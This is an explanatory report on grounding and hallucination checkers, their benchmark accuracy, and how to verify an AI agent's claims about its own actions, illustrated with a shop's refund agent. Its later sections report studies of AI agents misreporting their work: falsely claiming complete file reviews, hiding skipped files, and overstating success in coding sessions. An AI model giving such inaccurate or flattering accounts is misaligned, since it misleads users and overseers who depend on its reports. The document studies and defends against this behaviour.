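**Entailment classifiers** are small models that take two texts and estimate the probability that the first supports the second, contradicts it, or does neither. HallDetect uses one with 435 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It divides the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, which gives up to 31 overlapping chunks, and compares every claim with every chunk. The claim's score is:

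score = highest probability of support − highest probability of contradiction

The two probabilities can come from different chunks. Oukelmoun and colleagues give an example, with illustrative numbers, of a news summary that says a mayor opposed a transit plan. One chunk reports that a council member voted against the plan, which weakly supports the claim (0.18). Another quotes the mayor on the plan's benefits, which contradicts the claim (0.86). The score is 0.18 − 0.86 = −0.68, and any score of zero or below flags the whole summary.

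If all the scores are positive, HallDetect subtracts their geometric mean from 1 and flags the text when the result is at least 0.5. This method can miss claims that the source doesn't address, because their two probabilities are both low and their scores are close to zero. For example, if one such claim scores 0.02 and three others score 0.9, the result is 0.65 and HallDetect flags the reply. If nine others score 0.9, the result is 0.38 and the reply passes. The strict rule therefore catches contradictions in replies of any length but can miss an invented detail in a long one.

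**Small trained checkers** learn from examples made for the task. To train *MiniCheck*, its developers took each fact in a claim and had GPT-4 write two sentences that supported the fact only when combined. GPT-4 then wrote a document containing all the sentences, and other versions with one sentence missing. A checker trained on these documents has to combine evidence and detect when part of it is missing. The developers also made examples from real documents, bringing the total to about 14,000. The largest version of MiniCheck was also trained on 21,000 examples from an existing entailment dataset.

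*MiniCheck* normally judges whole sentences. Splitting them into smaller facts took two to four times as much computation without a consistent benefit. But the checker returns only a score for each sentence, which doesn't show which part is wrong.

**Detectors of unsupported words** skip the splitting step. *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) feeds the documents, the question and the answer into one model, which gives each token (a word or part of a word) in the answer a probability of being unsupported. The software then joins neighbouring tokens above 0.5 into a highlighted passage. The model was trained on model-written answers in which human annotators had marked the wrong words. In one example, according to the source, the third quartile separates the lowest 75% of the data from the highest 25%, but the answer had "highest 75%", so the annotator marked those two words.

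In the refund reply, such a detector should highlight "free". It wouldn't point to the policy's sentence about postage, so a reviewer would still have to find it. The documents, question and answer together must fit within 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 English words.

RT4CHART **checks each claim against chunks of the source and then against the whole source**. A language model first judges the claim against each chunk, which by default is a window of 25 sentences that overlaps the next by 10. The provisional verdict is "contradicted" if any window contradicts the claim, "entailed" if none contradicts it and at least one supports it, and otherwise that the claim is not in the source.

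The model then judges every claim again, this time against the full source. If a window produced a verdict, the model gets that window as a hint about where to look, but it must find the final evidence itself and can overturn the earlier result. In the free-trial example, this second check finds that the claim about the seven-day extension is supported after all. The model judges each of the five claims against three windows and then the full source, so the example takes 20 judgments after the splitting.

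**Removing the source** gives a test that needs no trained checker. A language model assigns a probability to each token of a text, given what comes before it. Bouke has a model score the finished answer with the source documents and again without them, and calculates for each sentence:

gap = average over its tokens of (log probability with the source − log probability without it)

If a typical token's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3 without the policy, the gap in natural log probability is about 1.1, which suggests that the sentence depends on the policy. If it falls only from 0.6 to 0.5, the gap is about 0.18, and the sentence looks suspicious. Removing each of five chunks in turn and repeating the test also shows which passage the sentence seems to depend on most.

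This test measures how much a sentence depends on the source text, which is different from whether the text supports it. "Within five days" is a common phrase in refund messages, so a model may give it a high probability even without the policy, and the test can then flag a correct sentence. Removing one chunk also changes the probability little if another chunk repeats the rule. An invented sentence about postage might pass, because any text about returns makes it more likely. But the scoring model can be different from the agent's model, so the test works on agents whose internal probabilities are unavailable.

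**Prompting a judge model** is the simplest design to set up. The developer gives a large language model the documents and the reply and asks for a verdict on the whole reply or on each sentence. One prompt can cover every step, work with new types of document and include a request for an explanation. This flexibility requires extra computation, since a large model has to read the full source and often writes out its reasoning before it answers.

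| Design | What it needs | What it marks | Cost and delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment classifier (HallDetect) | a language model to extract claims, and a small classifier | claims, each with its best evidence | one short piece of generated text, then up to 31 quick comparisons per claim |
| Small trained checker (*MiniCheck*) | a model trained for the task | sentences | one quick comparison per sentence and document |
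| Unsupported-word detector (LettuceDetect) | training answers with the wrong words marked | words and phrases | one pass; 30 to 60 answers a second on one graphics processor |
| Chunks, then whole source (RT4CHART) | a general language model, with no extra training | claims, with evidence and their place in the answer | many model judgments; about one cent per answer |
| Removing the source (Bouke) | a model that reveals its token probabilities | sentences, optionally with a likely source passage | two passes over the answer, or seven with five chunks |
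| Prompted judge | a capable language model and a prompt | whatever the prompt asks for | one or more long calls to a large model |

Checking the 13,000 claims in *MiniCheck*'s test set cost $107 with GPT-4 at 2024 prices and $0.24 with the largest *MiniCheck* model. At the stated rental price of $0.80 an hour, $0.24 pays for 18 minutes on one processor, or about 12 claims a second. In Bouke's comparison, a judge model with 14 billion parameters used about 47 times as much computation per sentence as the two-pass test on a model with 1.5 billion.

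Checking even a short text can take many comparisons. *MiniCheck* cites biographies of 110 to 150 words that each contain 26 to 41 facts. Checking every fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 comparisons for each one.

Generating text is likely to be the main cause of delay for a customer waiting for a reply, because a model writes it one token at a time. Classifiers check a claim in a single pass and can process many claims at once. The shop could run a small checker on every reply and a slower one only on the replies it flags, but errors the small checker missed would then never reach the slower one.

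### A commercial example: Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service for building applications on AI models, offers a ready-made grounding check. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* explains that the check takes a source, the user's question and the model's response, and returns two scores. The grounding score reflects whether the source supports the response, and the relevance score reflects whether the response answers the question.

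If the source lists London as the capital of the UK and Tokyo as the capital of Japan, and the user asks for Japan's capital, the answer "The capital of Japan is London" gets a low grounding score. "The capital of UK is London" is grounded but gets a low relevance score. A response can also be ungrounded even when it uses a number from the source. In AWS's banking example, 23.99% is the charge for late credit card payments, so a response that calls it the card's transaction charge is ungrounded.

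The developer sets a minimum for each score, from 0 to 0.99. If both minimums are 0.7, a response fails when either score is below 0.7. The developer can choose the BLOCK setting, which replaces a failed response with a prepared message, or the NONE setting. According to AWS's *API GuardrailContextualGroundingFilterConfig*, NONE takes no action and only returns the detection result in the trace, a technical record of the check.

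Several details would matter to the shop:

- The default version, Classic, doesn't support conversational uses. It lowers the grounding score for anything the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing, so "I'm sorry the jacket didn't fit" could count against a reply. The Standard version allows for such language.
- The two versions can score the same response differently, so AWS advises developers to test their thresholds again after switching.
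- The source can have up to 100,000 characters, the question 1,000 and the response 5,000. If there are several sources, the service evaluates them together, so the shop still has to remove outdated policies itself.
- The service checks relevance in chunks, and one relevant chunk makes the whole response count as relevant. If the application shows text as the model writes it, the user may see an entire irrelevant response before the service marks it.

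AWS's documentation gives no formula for the grounding score, so the shop can't calculate whether one false claim among four would bring a reply's score below 0.7. It would have to find out by testing replies with known errors.

Blocking the reply also wouldn't reverse a refund that the agent has already issued. AWS's separate guidance for agents, *AGENTSEC07-BP02 Clear confidence indicators and manipulation warnings*, recommends giving people a grounding score, with a plain-language explanation next to it, when they are judging whether an agent's recommendation is correct. For people who must approve a high-risk action, it recommends signals from systems independent of the agent, such as policy checks and alerts about unusual behaviour.

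## How often are grounding checks right, and what do they miss?

On the main public benchmark, the best grounding checkers of November 2026 average about 80% balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 50%. They reach 90% on texts that models wrote from supplied documents, the closest match to the shop's refund replies. But errors are rare in these texts, so most of the claims a checker flags can still be correct. Even a perfect checker would pass some false replies, because they match a source that is wrong or incomplete.

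### How the benchmarks are built

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) collected natural errors by having six language models write 17,790 texts from supplied material. The models answered everyday questions from three web passages, described restaurants and bars from business data and reviews, and summarized news articles. Two annotators read each text independently and marked any words that contradicted the material or had no basis in it. They found errors in 43% of the texts, with the lowest rate in the answers (29%) and the highest in the business descriptions (69%).

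The annotators applied a strict rule. If a description said that a restaurant takes credit cards and the data didn't mention payment, they counted an error, even if the restaurant does take them.

All six models date from 2023, but newer ones still make such errors. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites a leaderboard run by the company Vectara. The leaderboard's table for October 2026 gives hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2% for document summaries by the latest OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI models.

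LLM-AggreFact combines RAGTruth with ten other datasets. Each item has one or more documents, a claim, and a human label for whether the documents support the claim (*A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*). Sources of the claims include news and meeting summaries, search engines' answers, replies to experts' questions, and Wikipedia. The leaderboard averages balanced accuracy over the eleven datasets, so RAGTruth's 16,371 test claims carry the same weight as the 358 from Wikipedia.

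Planted errors are much easier to detect than natural ones. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained detectors that scored an F1 of 99.6% on HaluEval, a benchmark whose makers told a model to invent errors. The same method scored 66% to 69% on benchmarks of natural errors. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) reports a similar gap for detectors that read a model's internal activity, with an AUROC of almost 1 on HaluEval and 0.83 on RAGTruth. A checker's advertised accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of error it was measured on.

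### Scores from October 2025 to November 2026

*HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, October 2025) presented a small model that reasons in writing, gives a verdict and cites the passage it based the verdict on. On the RAGTruth part of LLM-AggreFact, the model matched a later, larger version of MiniCheck and slightly outscored IBM's Granite Guardian. Without the written reasoning, its RAGTruth score fell by about 22 points.

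By November 2026, "decision models", which answer a closed question with a probability instead of writing text, held the top five places on the leaderboard. GauntletScore, a commercial product, asks models from different companies about each part of a claim and counts a contradiction only when two of them agree.

| Checker | Date | RAGTruth | Average of all 11 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | October 2025 | 82.2% | 76.5% |
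| HalluGuard | October 2025 | 84.0% | 75.7% |
| MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | October 2025 | 84.0% | 77.4% |
| Clef | November 2026 | 87.3% | 79.0% |
| GauntletScore | November 2026 | 87.8% | 79.5% |
| nimble-v4-max | November 2026 | 90.5% | 79.5% |

The best average in the 2025 comparison was 77.6%, so the top score has risen by about two points in a year. The ranking of the top systems means little, because the top five published systems are within about one point of each other and the 95% confidence interval for GauntletScore's average runs from 78.5% to 80.5%. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore, but they froze the system before the test, ran it once and published its verdict on every claim.

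### How many flags are real errors

Balanced accuracy doesn't show how many flags are false. In the RAGTruth part of the benchmark, only 1,269 of the 16,371 claims (7.8%) are labelled "unsupported". The table below uses HalluGuard's published counts, and counts calculated from the published rates for GauntletScore and for one of its component models used alone.

| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Flags that are real errors |
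|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalluGuard | 84.0% | 984 | 282 | 1,396 | 41% |
| One GauntletScore component | 85.8% | 1,001 | 268 | 1,102 | 48% |
| GauntletScore | 87.8% | 1,152 | 117 | 2,280 | 34% |

GauntletScore has the highest balanced accuracy and the lowest precision. It catches about 150 more errors than its own component but raises nearly 1,200 more false alarms. That may be worthwhile for a shop that would lose money on a false promise, but not for one with a single reviewer.

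Grounding checks are more reliable when they pass a claim than when they flag one. Errors make up 2.0% of the claims that HalluGuard passes, down from 7.8% before the check, and 0.9% of the claims that GauntletScore passes.

HalluGuard wrongly flags 9.3% of supported claims. If we again assume that mistakes are independent, a shop that holds back any reply with a flagged claim would hold back about a third of the replies whose four claims are all supported. With GauntletScore, it would hold back almost half.

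### Finding the wrong words

Checkers do worse when they have to mark exactly which words are wrong. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) explains that RAGTruth's official score for this task compares the checker's marks with the annotators' character by character. If the annotators marked only "free" and the checker marks "return postage is free", the checker gets full recall but low precision.

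Yu and colleagues tested RT4CHART and LettuceDetect on a relabelled version of RAGTruth. RT4CHART scored an F1 of 47.5%, with 39.9% precision and 58.6% recall. LettuceDetect scored 41.9%, with 72.7% precision and 29.4% recall. A reviewer could usually trust LettuceDetect's highlights, but the tool missed most of the wrong text. RT4CHART found more of it but often highlighted whole sentences.

On the easier task of detecting whether an answer contains any error, RT4CHART's F1 was 84.5% and LettuceDetect's was 68.1%. Yu and colleagues built both RT4CHART and the new labels, so an independent test would help.

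### How far to trust the labels

All these scores depend on the human labels being correct. RAGTruth's two annotators agreed on 91.8% of whole texts but on only 78.8% of the marked passages. When other researchers relabelled 408 of the texts, the number of marked errors rose from 86 to 865.

Errors that annotators miss make a good checker look worse than it is. If annotators mark 800 errors among 10,000 claims and overlook another 184, a perfect checker will flag all 984, but 184 will count as false alarms, giving a precision of 81%. Some of the false alarms in the table above are therefore probably real errors, although nobody has relabelled that whole set of claims to find out how many.

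Labels can also be too harsh. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, examined 1,749 claims from 14 benchmarks, including all the datasets in LLM-AggreFact. They judged 6.7% of the claims mislabelled and 9.1% ambiguous. One ambiguous claim mentions the "Red Devils", while the article mentions "United". Someone who knows that both names refer to Manchester United will accept the claim, but others may reject it.

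After Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous claims, MiniCheck fell from second to fifth place among nine checkers. The researchers had already filtered out many vague statements, so their percentages don't describe the full benchmarks. But a change that large shows that a lead of one or two points means little.

Some disagreement is about what the label should measure. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, had people judge whether 900 short answers were true. Two people labelled the same sample, and their agreement was 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Automatic labelling methods agreed with the human labels substantially less.

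One reason is that many of these methods compare an answer with a short reference and reject anything extra. Suppose the reference for a question about Australia's capital is "Canberra", and the answer adds the year Parliament moved there. The year is true, but the reference doesn't support it. For most combinations of judge and answering model, agreement with people improved when the researchers told the judge to look for false claims instead of unsupported ones.

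### What real checkers get wrong

Claims that need evidence from several places are hard to check, especially for small models. Suppose a returns policy excludes sale items from refunds, and a separate price list shows that a customer's jacket was in the spring sale. The checker has to combine the two documents to find that they contradict "your jacket qualifies for a refund".

In Seo and colleagues' tests, MiniCheck's macro-F1 was 82.0% on claims from LLM-AggreFact, 74.9% on claims that require several steps of reasoning, and 59.3% on a set that includes financial tables and other structured data. OpenAI's o1, a much larger model, scored 85.4%, 85.3% and 75.1% on the same three sets when its prompt included worked examples. Adding artificial multi-step examples to a small model's training data closed part of the gap, raising its score on the hardest set from 58.5% to 66.0%.

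A grounding check that only looks for a claim's numbers in the source can pass a wrong claim. In a RAGTruth example, a web page says that 3D ultrasound scans work best between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy, with the best pictures between 24 and 30. The model's answer gives 20 to 32 weeks as the range for the best pictures, and the check would pass it because both numbers are on the page.

A checker that requires exact matches can reject harmless rounding, such as "1,000" for 1,000.3. GauntletScore has a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source. Hobbs and Hinson report that, on the full benchmark, this rule caught 29 unsupported claims and wrongly rejected 107 supported ones.

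Accuracy also tends to fall with longer sources. The GauntletScore component in the table above was 80.2% accurate on sources under 200 words and 74.7% accurate on those of 800 words or more. GauntletScore itself fell from 81.0% to 77.4%. The mix of datasets differs between short and long sources, so length may not explain the whole drop.

A typical miss is a single wrong detail in a long summary. On news summaries of several sentences, the component caught 21 of 57 unsupported claims, and GauntletScore caught 33. In many of the errors that only GauntletScore caught, the summary swapped two sides, gave a wrong time or quantity, or named a writer the article didn't mention. GauntletScore found most of these errors by checking the summary one sentence at a time.

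RAGTruth is a poor guide to how a checker would handle a long policy manual, because the sources for its question-answering task are at most about 2,800 characters long. Chen and colleagues built the TRIVIA+ benchmark partly to fill this gap. Its sources average 9,300 characters, and the longest has 94,000.

The last common weakness is in checking claims about unfamiliar subjects. *InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of shortening "net revenue attributable to the parent company" to "net revenue". This looks like a fair paraphrase to someone without accounting knowledge, but the two figures can differ. Another example turns a company's forecast of growth into a statement that it grew.

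In one test, models had to name which of six kinds of error had been planted in summaries. GPT-5 correctly identified the kind for 57% of the errors involving names and terms, but for only 17% of those that reversed cause and effect or the order of events. It may have noticed more errors than it could classify. It also reported errors too often, recognizing only 41% of the error-free summaries as error-free.

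On ExpertQA, the part of LLM-AggreFact with questions written by specialists, the leading systems of November 2026 score between 59% and 61%, and a small Llama model from 2024 scored 57.8%. Labelling errors are probably part of the reason systems of such different ability score nearly the same. Seo and colleagues' corrections support this explanation, since at least seven of 50 sampled ExpertQA claims labelled unsupported were in fact supported.

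### What a perfect grounding check would still pass

Suppose a checker never made any of these mistakes. It would still pass four kinds of bad answer.

The simplest error that grounding checks miss is a claim copied accurately from a false or outdated source, such as the shop's policy page with the old refund time. The problem is subtler in research reports. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeepFact* that a cited paper may be disputed or cherry-picked, so a claim can match its citation and still go against most of the evidence.

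The agent may also fail to retrieve the relevant document. Suppose a holiday notice gives customers until 31 January to return gifts, but the agent finds only the standard 30-day policy and tells a customer that it is too late. A checker that receives the same documents as the agent will mark that answer as grounded. It could catch the error only by running its own search.

Grounding checks miss omissions because they only check the claims a reply makes. "You can return the jacket within 30 days" is fully supported, but it misleads the customer if the policy also requires the original tags. To catch such omissions, the shop could list the conditions that every returns reply must mention and check each reply for them.

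A citation can be correct even if the model didn't use the cited document to produce its answer. The model may answer from what it learned in training and then attach a document that happens to agree. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalization and estimates that it affected up to 57% of citations in its experiment.

Such an agent may keep writing "five days" after the shop changes its refund time to seven. A grounding check should catch that reply, but passing scores from the week before would have given no warning. The shop can test for the problem by changing a figure in a copy of the policy and seeing whether the agent's answer changes too.

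### Audits of products in use

Unlike the 2023 search-engine audit, two later audits of other products checked truth as well as citations.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2024) asked more than 200 legal questions of research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which retrieve legal documents before answering. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source that didn't support it. By this measure, the tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. One answer relied on an abortion-law standard that the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The old judgment does support that answer, so catching the error requires checking whether the judgment is still good law. The audited versions are now more than two years old.

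The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC audited news answers in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy problems in 20%. The answers date from mid-2025, so the figures describe systems about a year and a half old. The journalists also marked answers down for missing context, which a grounding check would not have detected.

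Deep-research agents are harder to audit because they search widely and write long, cited reports that even experts struggle to check. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to verify claims from reports in their own fields, including hidden test claims whose correct labels were already known. The specialists got only 60.8% of the test claims right. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds in which AI checkers challenged the existing labels with evidence and the specialists decided whether to change them.

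## Can an agent's account of its own work be trusted?

Agents' reports of their own work are wrong often enough to need checking. In real coding sessions, more than a third of work reports contained a false or unsupported claim. In a test with long file reviews, more than half of the reports left the user unaware that the agent had never opened some of the files. These errors are easier to prove than most because the software running the agent logs its actions.

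### Why documents can't settle claims about actions

To find out whether the agent issued a refund, a checker needs the execution record rather than the returns policy. A timeout can make that record misleading, so the checker also needs the list of refunds on the customer's account.

Checking the current state isn't enough by itself either. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) studied agents that traded with one another. Of their false claims, 84.5% concerned past actions, with 137 about payments and 70 about product transfers. The agents' tools showed only current stock levels, and comparing levels before and after could cleanly settle only 4 of the 70 false transfer claims. Similarly, a shop that sees only that a customer has $240 of store credit can't tell whether it came from this morning's refund or last month's gift card.

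### False statements, silence and overstated results

The simplest error is a false statement about what the agent did, such as "I've refunded $240" when it never called the refund function. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent's welcome email to a new employee mentioned an attached handbook, but its tool call contained no attachment. A reviewer can catch such errors by comparing the claim with the log.

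A report can also mislead by leaving something out. If a customer asked for refunds on two jackets and the agent writes only "I've refunded $240 for the blue jacket", the report may be true but doesn't mention the second jacket. To notice the omission, a checker has to go through the customer's request and look for each part of it in the log.

Finally, an agent can carry out a real action and overstate what it achieved. Suppose the payment system accepts the refund request but holds it for review, and the agent writes that the money is on its way. The log shows a successful call, so the checker must compare the agent's claim with the refund's actual status. Advani calls it false success when an agent reports success but the system's final state contradicts the report.

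### Reports on long file reviews

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often agents misreport work that they could have done. Some earlier tests had broken the agents' tools or removed files they needed. The new test, OverclaimBench, leaves everything working. Its five scenarios each ask for a one-page brief based on a set of files:

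- a security audit of a billing service (100 files);
- a review of a cloud infrastructure configuration (100 files);
- a decision on whether to release payments software (221 files);
- a check of mathematical proofs (240 files);
- a plan for a software team's next round of work (519 documents).

Twelve models attempted each scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the first three scenarios, for a total of 1,140 runs. The prompts asked the agents to explain how they had scoped their review and put no pressure on them to cheat. Lack of room can't explain the files that the eight proprietary models skipped, because the largest scenario filled only 76% of their smallest context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once).

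Ordinary software measured which files each agent had read. For every file, it listed the lines that appeared in no other file in the scenario. A file counted as touched if at least one of those lines appeared in a tool's output, whether the agent had opened the file, searched it or printed many files together. Files read by subagents, which are helper agents started by the agent itself, also counted. Seeing only a file's name in a directory listing didn't count.

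This definition is lenient, since an agent that saw one line of a 400-line file counted as having touched it. Even among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% saw less than half of the unique lines.

A judge model then compared the agent's final message and saved report with the list of untouched files. It sorted the incomplete reviews by whether the agent disclosed the gap, did not mention it, or explicitly claimed a full review.

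| Runs | Touched every file | Disclosed the gap | Left the gap out | Falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,140 | 366 | 152 | 213 | 409 |
| Claude Opus 5 (100) | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6-sol (100) | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok-4.6 (100) | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). They gave misleading accounts of 80.4% of these incomplete runs, falsely claiming a full review in 52.8% and not mentioning the untouched files in 27.5%. The share of incomplete runs with misleading accounts ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

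The models also misled in different ways. A checker that looks only for false statements could catch all 36 of Opus 5's misleading reports but only 8 of Grok's 62.

In *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, Nolan (2026) reports a similar example from real use that she heard from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A user gave Claude Code 80 files to review and fix. It reported that all 80 were done but had opened only 11.

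Smyth and colleagues had planted one to four defects in each scenario to find out whether the skipped files mattered. Agents that touched every file missed 32.4% of the defects. Those that didn't mention skipping files missed 42.0%, and those that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2%, about 1.8 times the rate for agents that touched every file. The ratio is rough because it pools scenarios of different difficulty.

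Much of the problem comes from agents not reading the evidence. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines, and 1.8% when they hadn't. Agents that disclosed a gap in their review missed the most defects, 76.8%, but their users knew the review was incomplete. Users don't get that warning when an agent falsely claims its review is complete.

Requiring agents to delegate made their reviews more complete but did not make their reports more honest. In a separate experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues required agents to use subagents in 600 runs and prohibited it in another 600. Requiring subagents cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195, but the share of those reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The total number of misleading reports still fell, from about 276 to 183, because fewer reviews were incomplete.

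The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that training rewards agents for appearing to finish. That would fit Wen and colleagues' finding that training on approval makes wrong answers more convincing. OpenAI has tried to correct the problem by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change and were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

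The headline rates shouldn't be applied to everyday tasks. Smyth and colleagues made the scenarios demanding partly because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined the scenarios mainly by testing Claude Opus. A refund takes a few steps, so the shop's agent has far less work to skip than an agent in those scenarios.

### Reports from real coding sessions

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations between developers and coding agents. They first collected claims that an agent conceded were wrong or unsupported after a developer challenged them. They sorted 339 such claims into four categories, with some claims in more than one.

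| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported that a to-do list had grown from 6 items to 14, but it had added four, making ten |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported that a new fix was live and healthy, but the health check was for an older version |
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent wrote "Done" after 225 tests passed, but it had sent the changes to the wrong place |
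| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed silent audio on one component without ruling out the others |

Most of these claims accompanied real work. In one case, the agent tested a rebuilt plugin with a simulated version of the program it was meant to run in. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin should start normally. The plugin hung on the next try. To report accurately, the agent would have had to tell the user that the test was simulated and that nobody had yet tried the plugin in the real program.

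Collecting admitted errors can't show how common errors are, since it misses any that the developer didn't notice. Yang and colleagues therefore sampled 435 other work reports and compared each with the records that preceded it. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and 100 of those had two or more. The researchers count a claim as unfaithful if the record contradicts it or if it goes further than the evidence allows, so not all of these claims were false. The sessions came from developers who had chosen to publish their logs, and reports inside companies may differ.

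When a developer challenged the agent, correcting the error took an average of 4.3 more user turns and 12.71 minutes. Half of the cases took less than six minutes, but one in ten took more than 32. These times include finishing or repairing the work, but they cover only the agent's logged response and execution time. They exclude the time the developer spent reading and thinking, so the total time developers lost is unknown. They may lose more when nobody challenges the report and the next coding request builds on it.

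A stricter definition of an unsupported report gives a lower rate. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on building, extending or improving other agents. It counted a final report as unsupported only if the report contradicted the agent's own actions, the files it delivered or feedback it had already received. Failing a hidden test later didn't make a report unsupported. By this standard, 6 of 42 reports on newly built agents and 3 of 19 on improved agents were unsupported.

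All nine contradicted reports were among the 40 that claimed completion, a rate of 22.5%. None of the 21 reports that disclosed a partial failure was contradicted. An agent's admission that something went wrong therefore seems more believable than its claim of success, but with only 21 such admissions, their true error rate could still be as high as about 13%.

In some of these errors, the agent did run a test, but on a different version from the one it delivered. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program worked on both example cases, but it had never run the exact file it delivered.

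The products that the coding agents worked on were themselves agents, and they had the same weakness. In 13 of 33 delivered extensions to existing products, the product reported results that its own logs or state contradicted. One reported that a change to a shared workspace had been applied exactly once, when it had never been applied to the local copy. Wang and colleagues point out that a "completed" entry in the log didn't show that the workspace had reached the right state.

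### A detector that compares reports with the record

Yang and colleagues used their four categories to build FaithDetector, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The detector receives the full work report and the record of everything before it, but not the developer's later complaints, which would reveal the answer. It extracts the report's checkable claims, compares each with the record, and returns a verdict with the relevant evidence.

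For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims in the report. The table covers 2,356 claims from 409 reports, with counts calculated from the published rates.

| | FaithDetector | Plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |
| Unfaithful claims caught | 421 of 484 (87%) | 289 of 484 (60%) |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged | 42 of 1,872 | 78 of 1,872 |
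| Flags that are real errors | 91% | 79% |

FaithDetector caught many more errors and raised fewer false alarms. In one case, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user moves down the page. The code had a "Load more" button instead, and only FaithDetector flagged the error.

The gain probably comes partly from checking every claim in turn, since a model asked an open question can stop after finding one or two errors, but the study didn't test which part of the design made the difference. The researchers also warn that their labels may share errors with the detector, so an independent test would be valuable.

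Some false alarms come from disagreement over how much a checker may infer. In one case, an agent reported that an installation command had created a file. The record showed that the file was missing beforehand and that the command, which normally creates it, had succeeded. Human labelers accepted the claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards. For a payment, the shop would probably want the stricter rule, which requires the agent to check the result.

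As with document checks, the detector's precision depends on how common errors are. About a fifth of the claims in this test were unfaithful. If only 2% of the shop's claims were unfaithful and the detector's error rates stayed the same, about 44% of the claims it flagged would be unfaithful.

### Checking the refund claim

Suppose the agent writes, "I've issued a $240 refund for your jacket." A record-based check takes four steps:

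1. Extract the claim. The checker turns the sentence into fields: the action is a refund, the amount is $240, and the status is complete. The reply doesn't include an order number, so the checker takes it from the agent's earlier account lookup.
2. Find the call. The checker searches the execution record for a refund call with that order number and amount.
3. Read the result. It looks at the payment system's response to that call, which might be a success, an error, a timeout or "accepted for review".
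4. Query the account. It asks the payment system for all refunds on the order, using a call that can read data but not change it.

Ordinary software can carry out the last three steps. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes such mechanical tests, such as checking whether an agent called a named tool, which arguments it supplied, and whether the final state reflects a recorded action. Claims that need interpretation go to a separate faithfulness checker. "I've sorted everything out" would need that checker, unless the shop bars its agent from making such claims.

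The verdict depends on how the log and the account fit together. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, allows three verdicts: supported, contradicted and undecidable. Applied to the refund, they might work like this:

| Execution record | Customer's account | Verdict on "I've issued a $240 refund" |
|---|---|---|
| Successful call for $240 | One completed refund of $240 | Supported |
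| Successful call for $240 | One refund of $24 | Contradicted |
| Call accepted for review | One pending refund of $240 | Contradicted, because the agent has only requested the refund |
| Complete, with no refund call | No refund | Contradicted |
| No refund call | One completed refund of $240 | Undecidable, because a person may have issued it or the log may be incomplete |
| Missing for that hour | Temporarily unavailable | Undecidable |

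An undecidable claim may be true, so the shop shouldn't count it as an agent error. It should hold the reply or query the account again, and find out why the evidence was missing. For the pending refund, it can keep the true part of the reply and change "issued" to "requested".

### What receipts prove

A receipt makes these checks more reliable by tying a claim to one logged event. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which the software that runs the agent creates a receipt for every tool call. The receipt contains the tool's name, the time, key facts from the result, and digital fingerprints of the input and output. The software signs it with a secret key that the model never receives.

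The agent receives the receipt's number and must attach it to any claim based on that call. If the agent invents a refund, it has no valid receipt to cite. If it reports $240 and the receipt shows $24, the checker finds the mismatch without interpreting prose.

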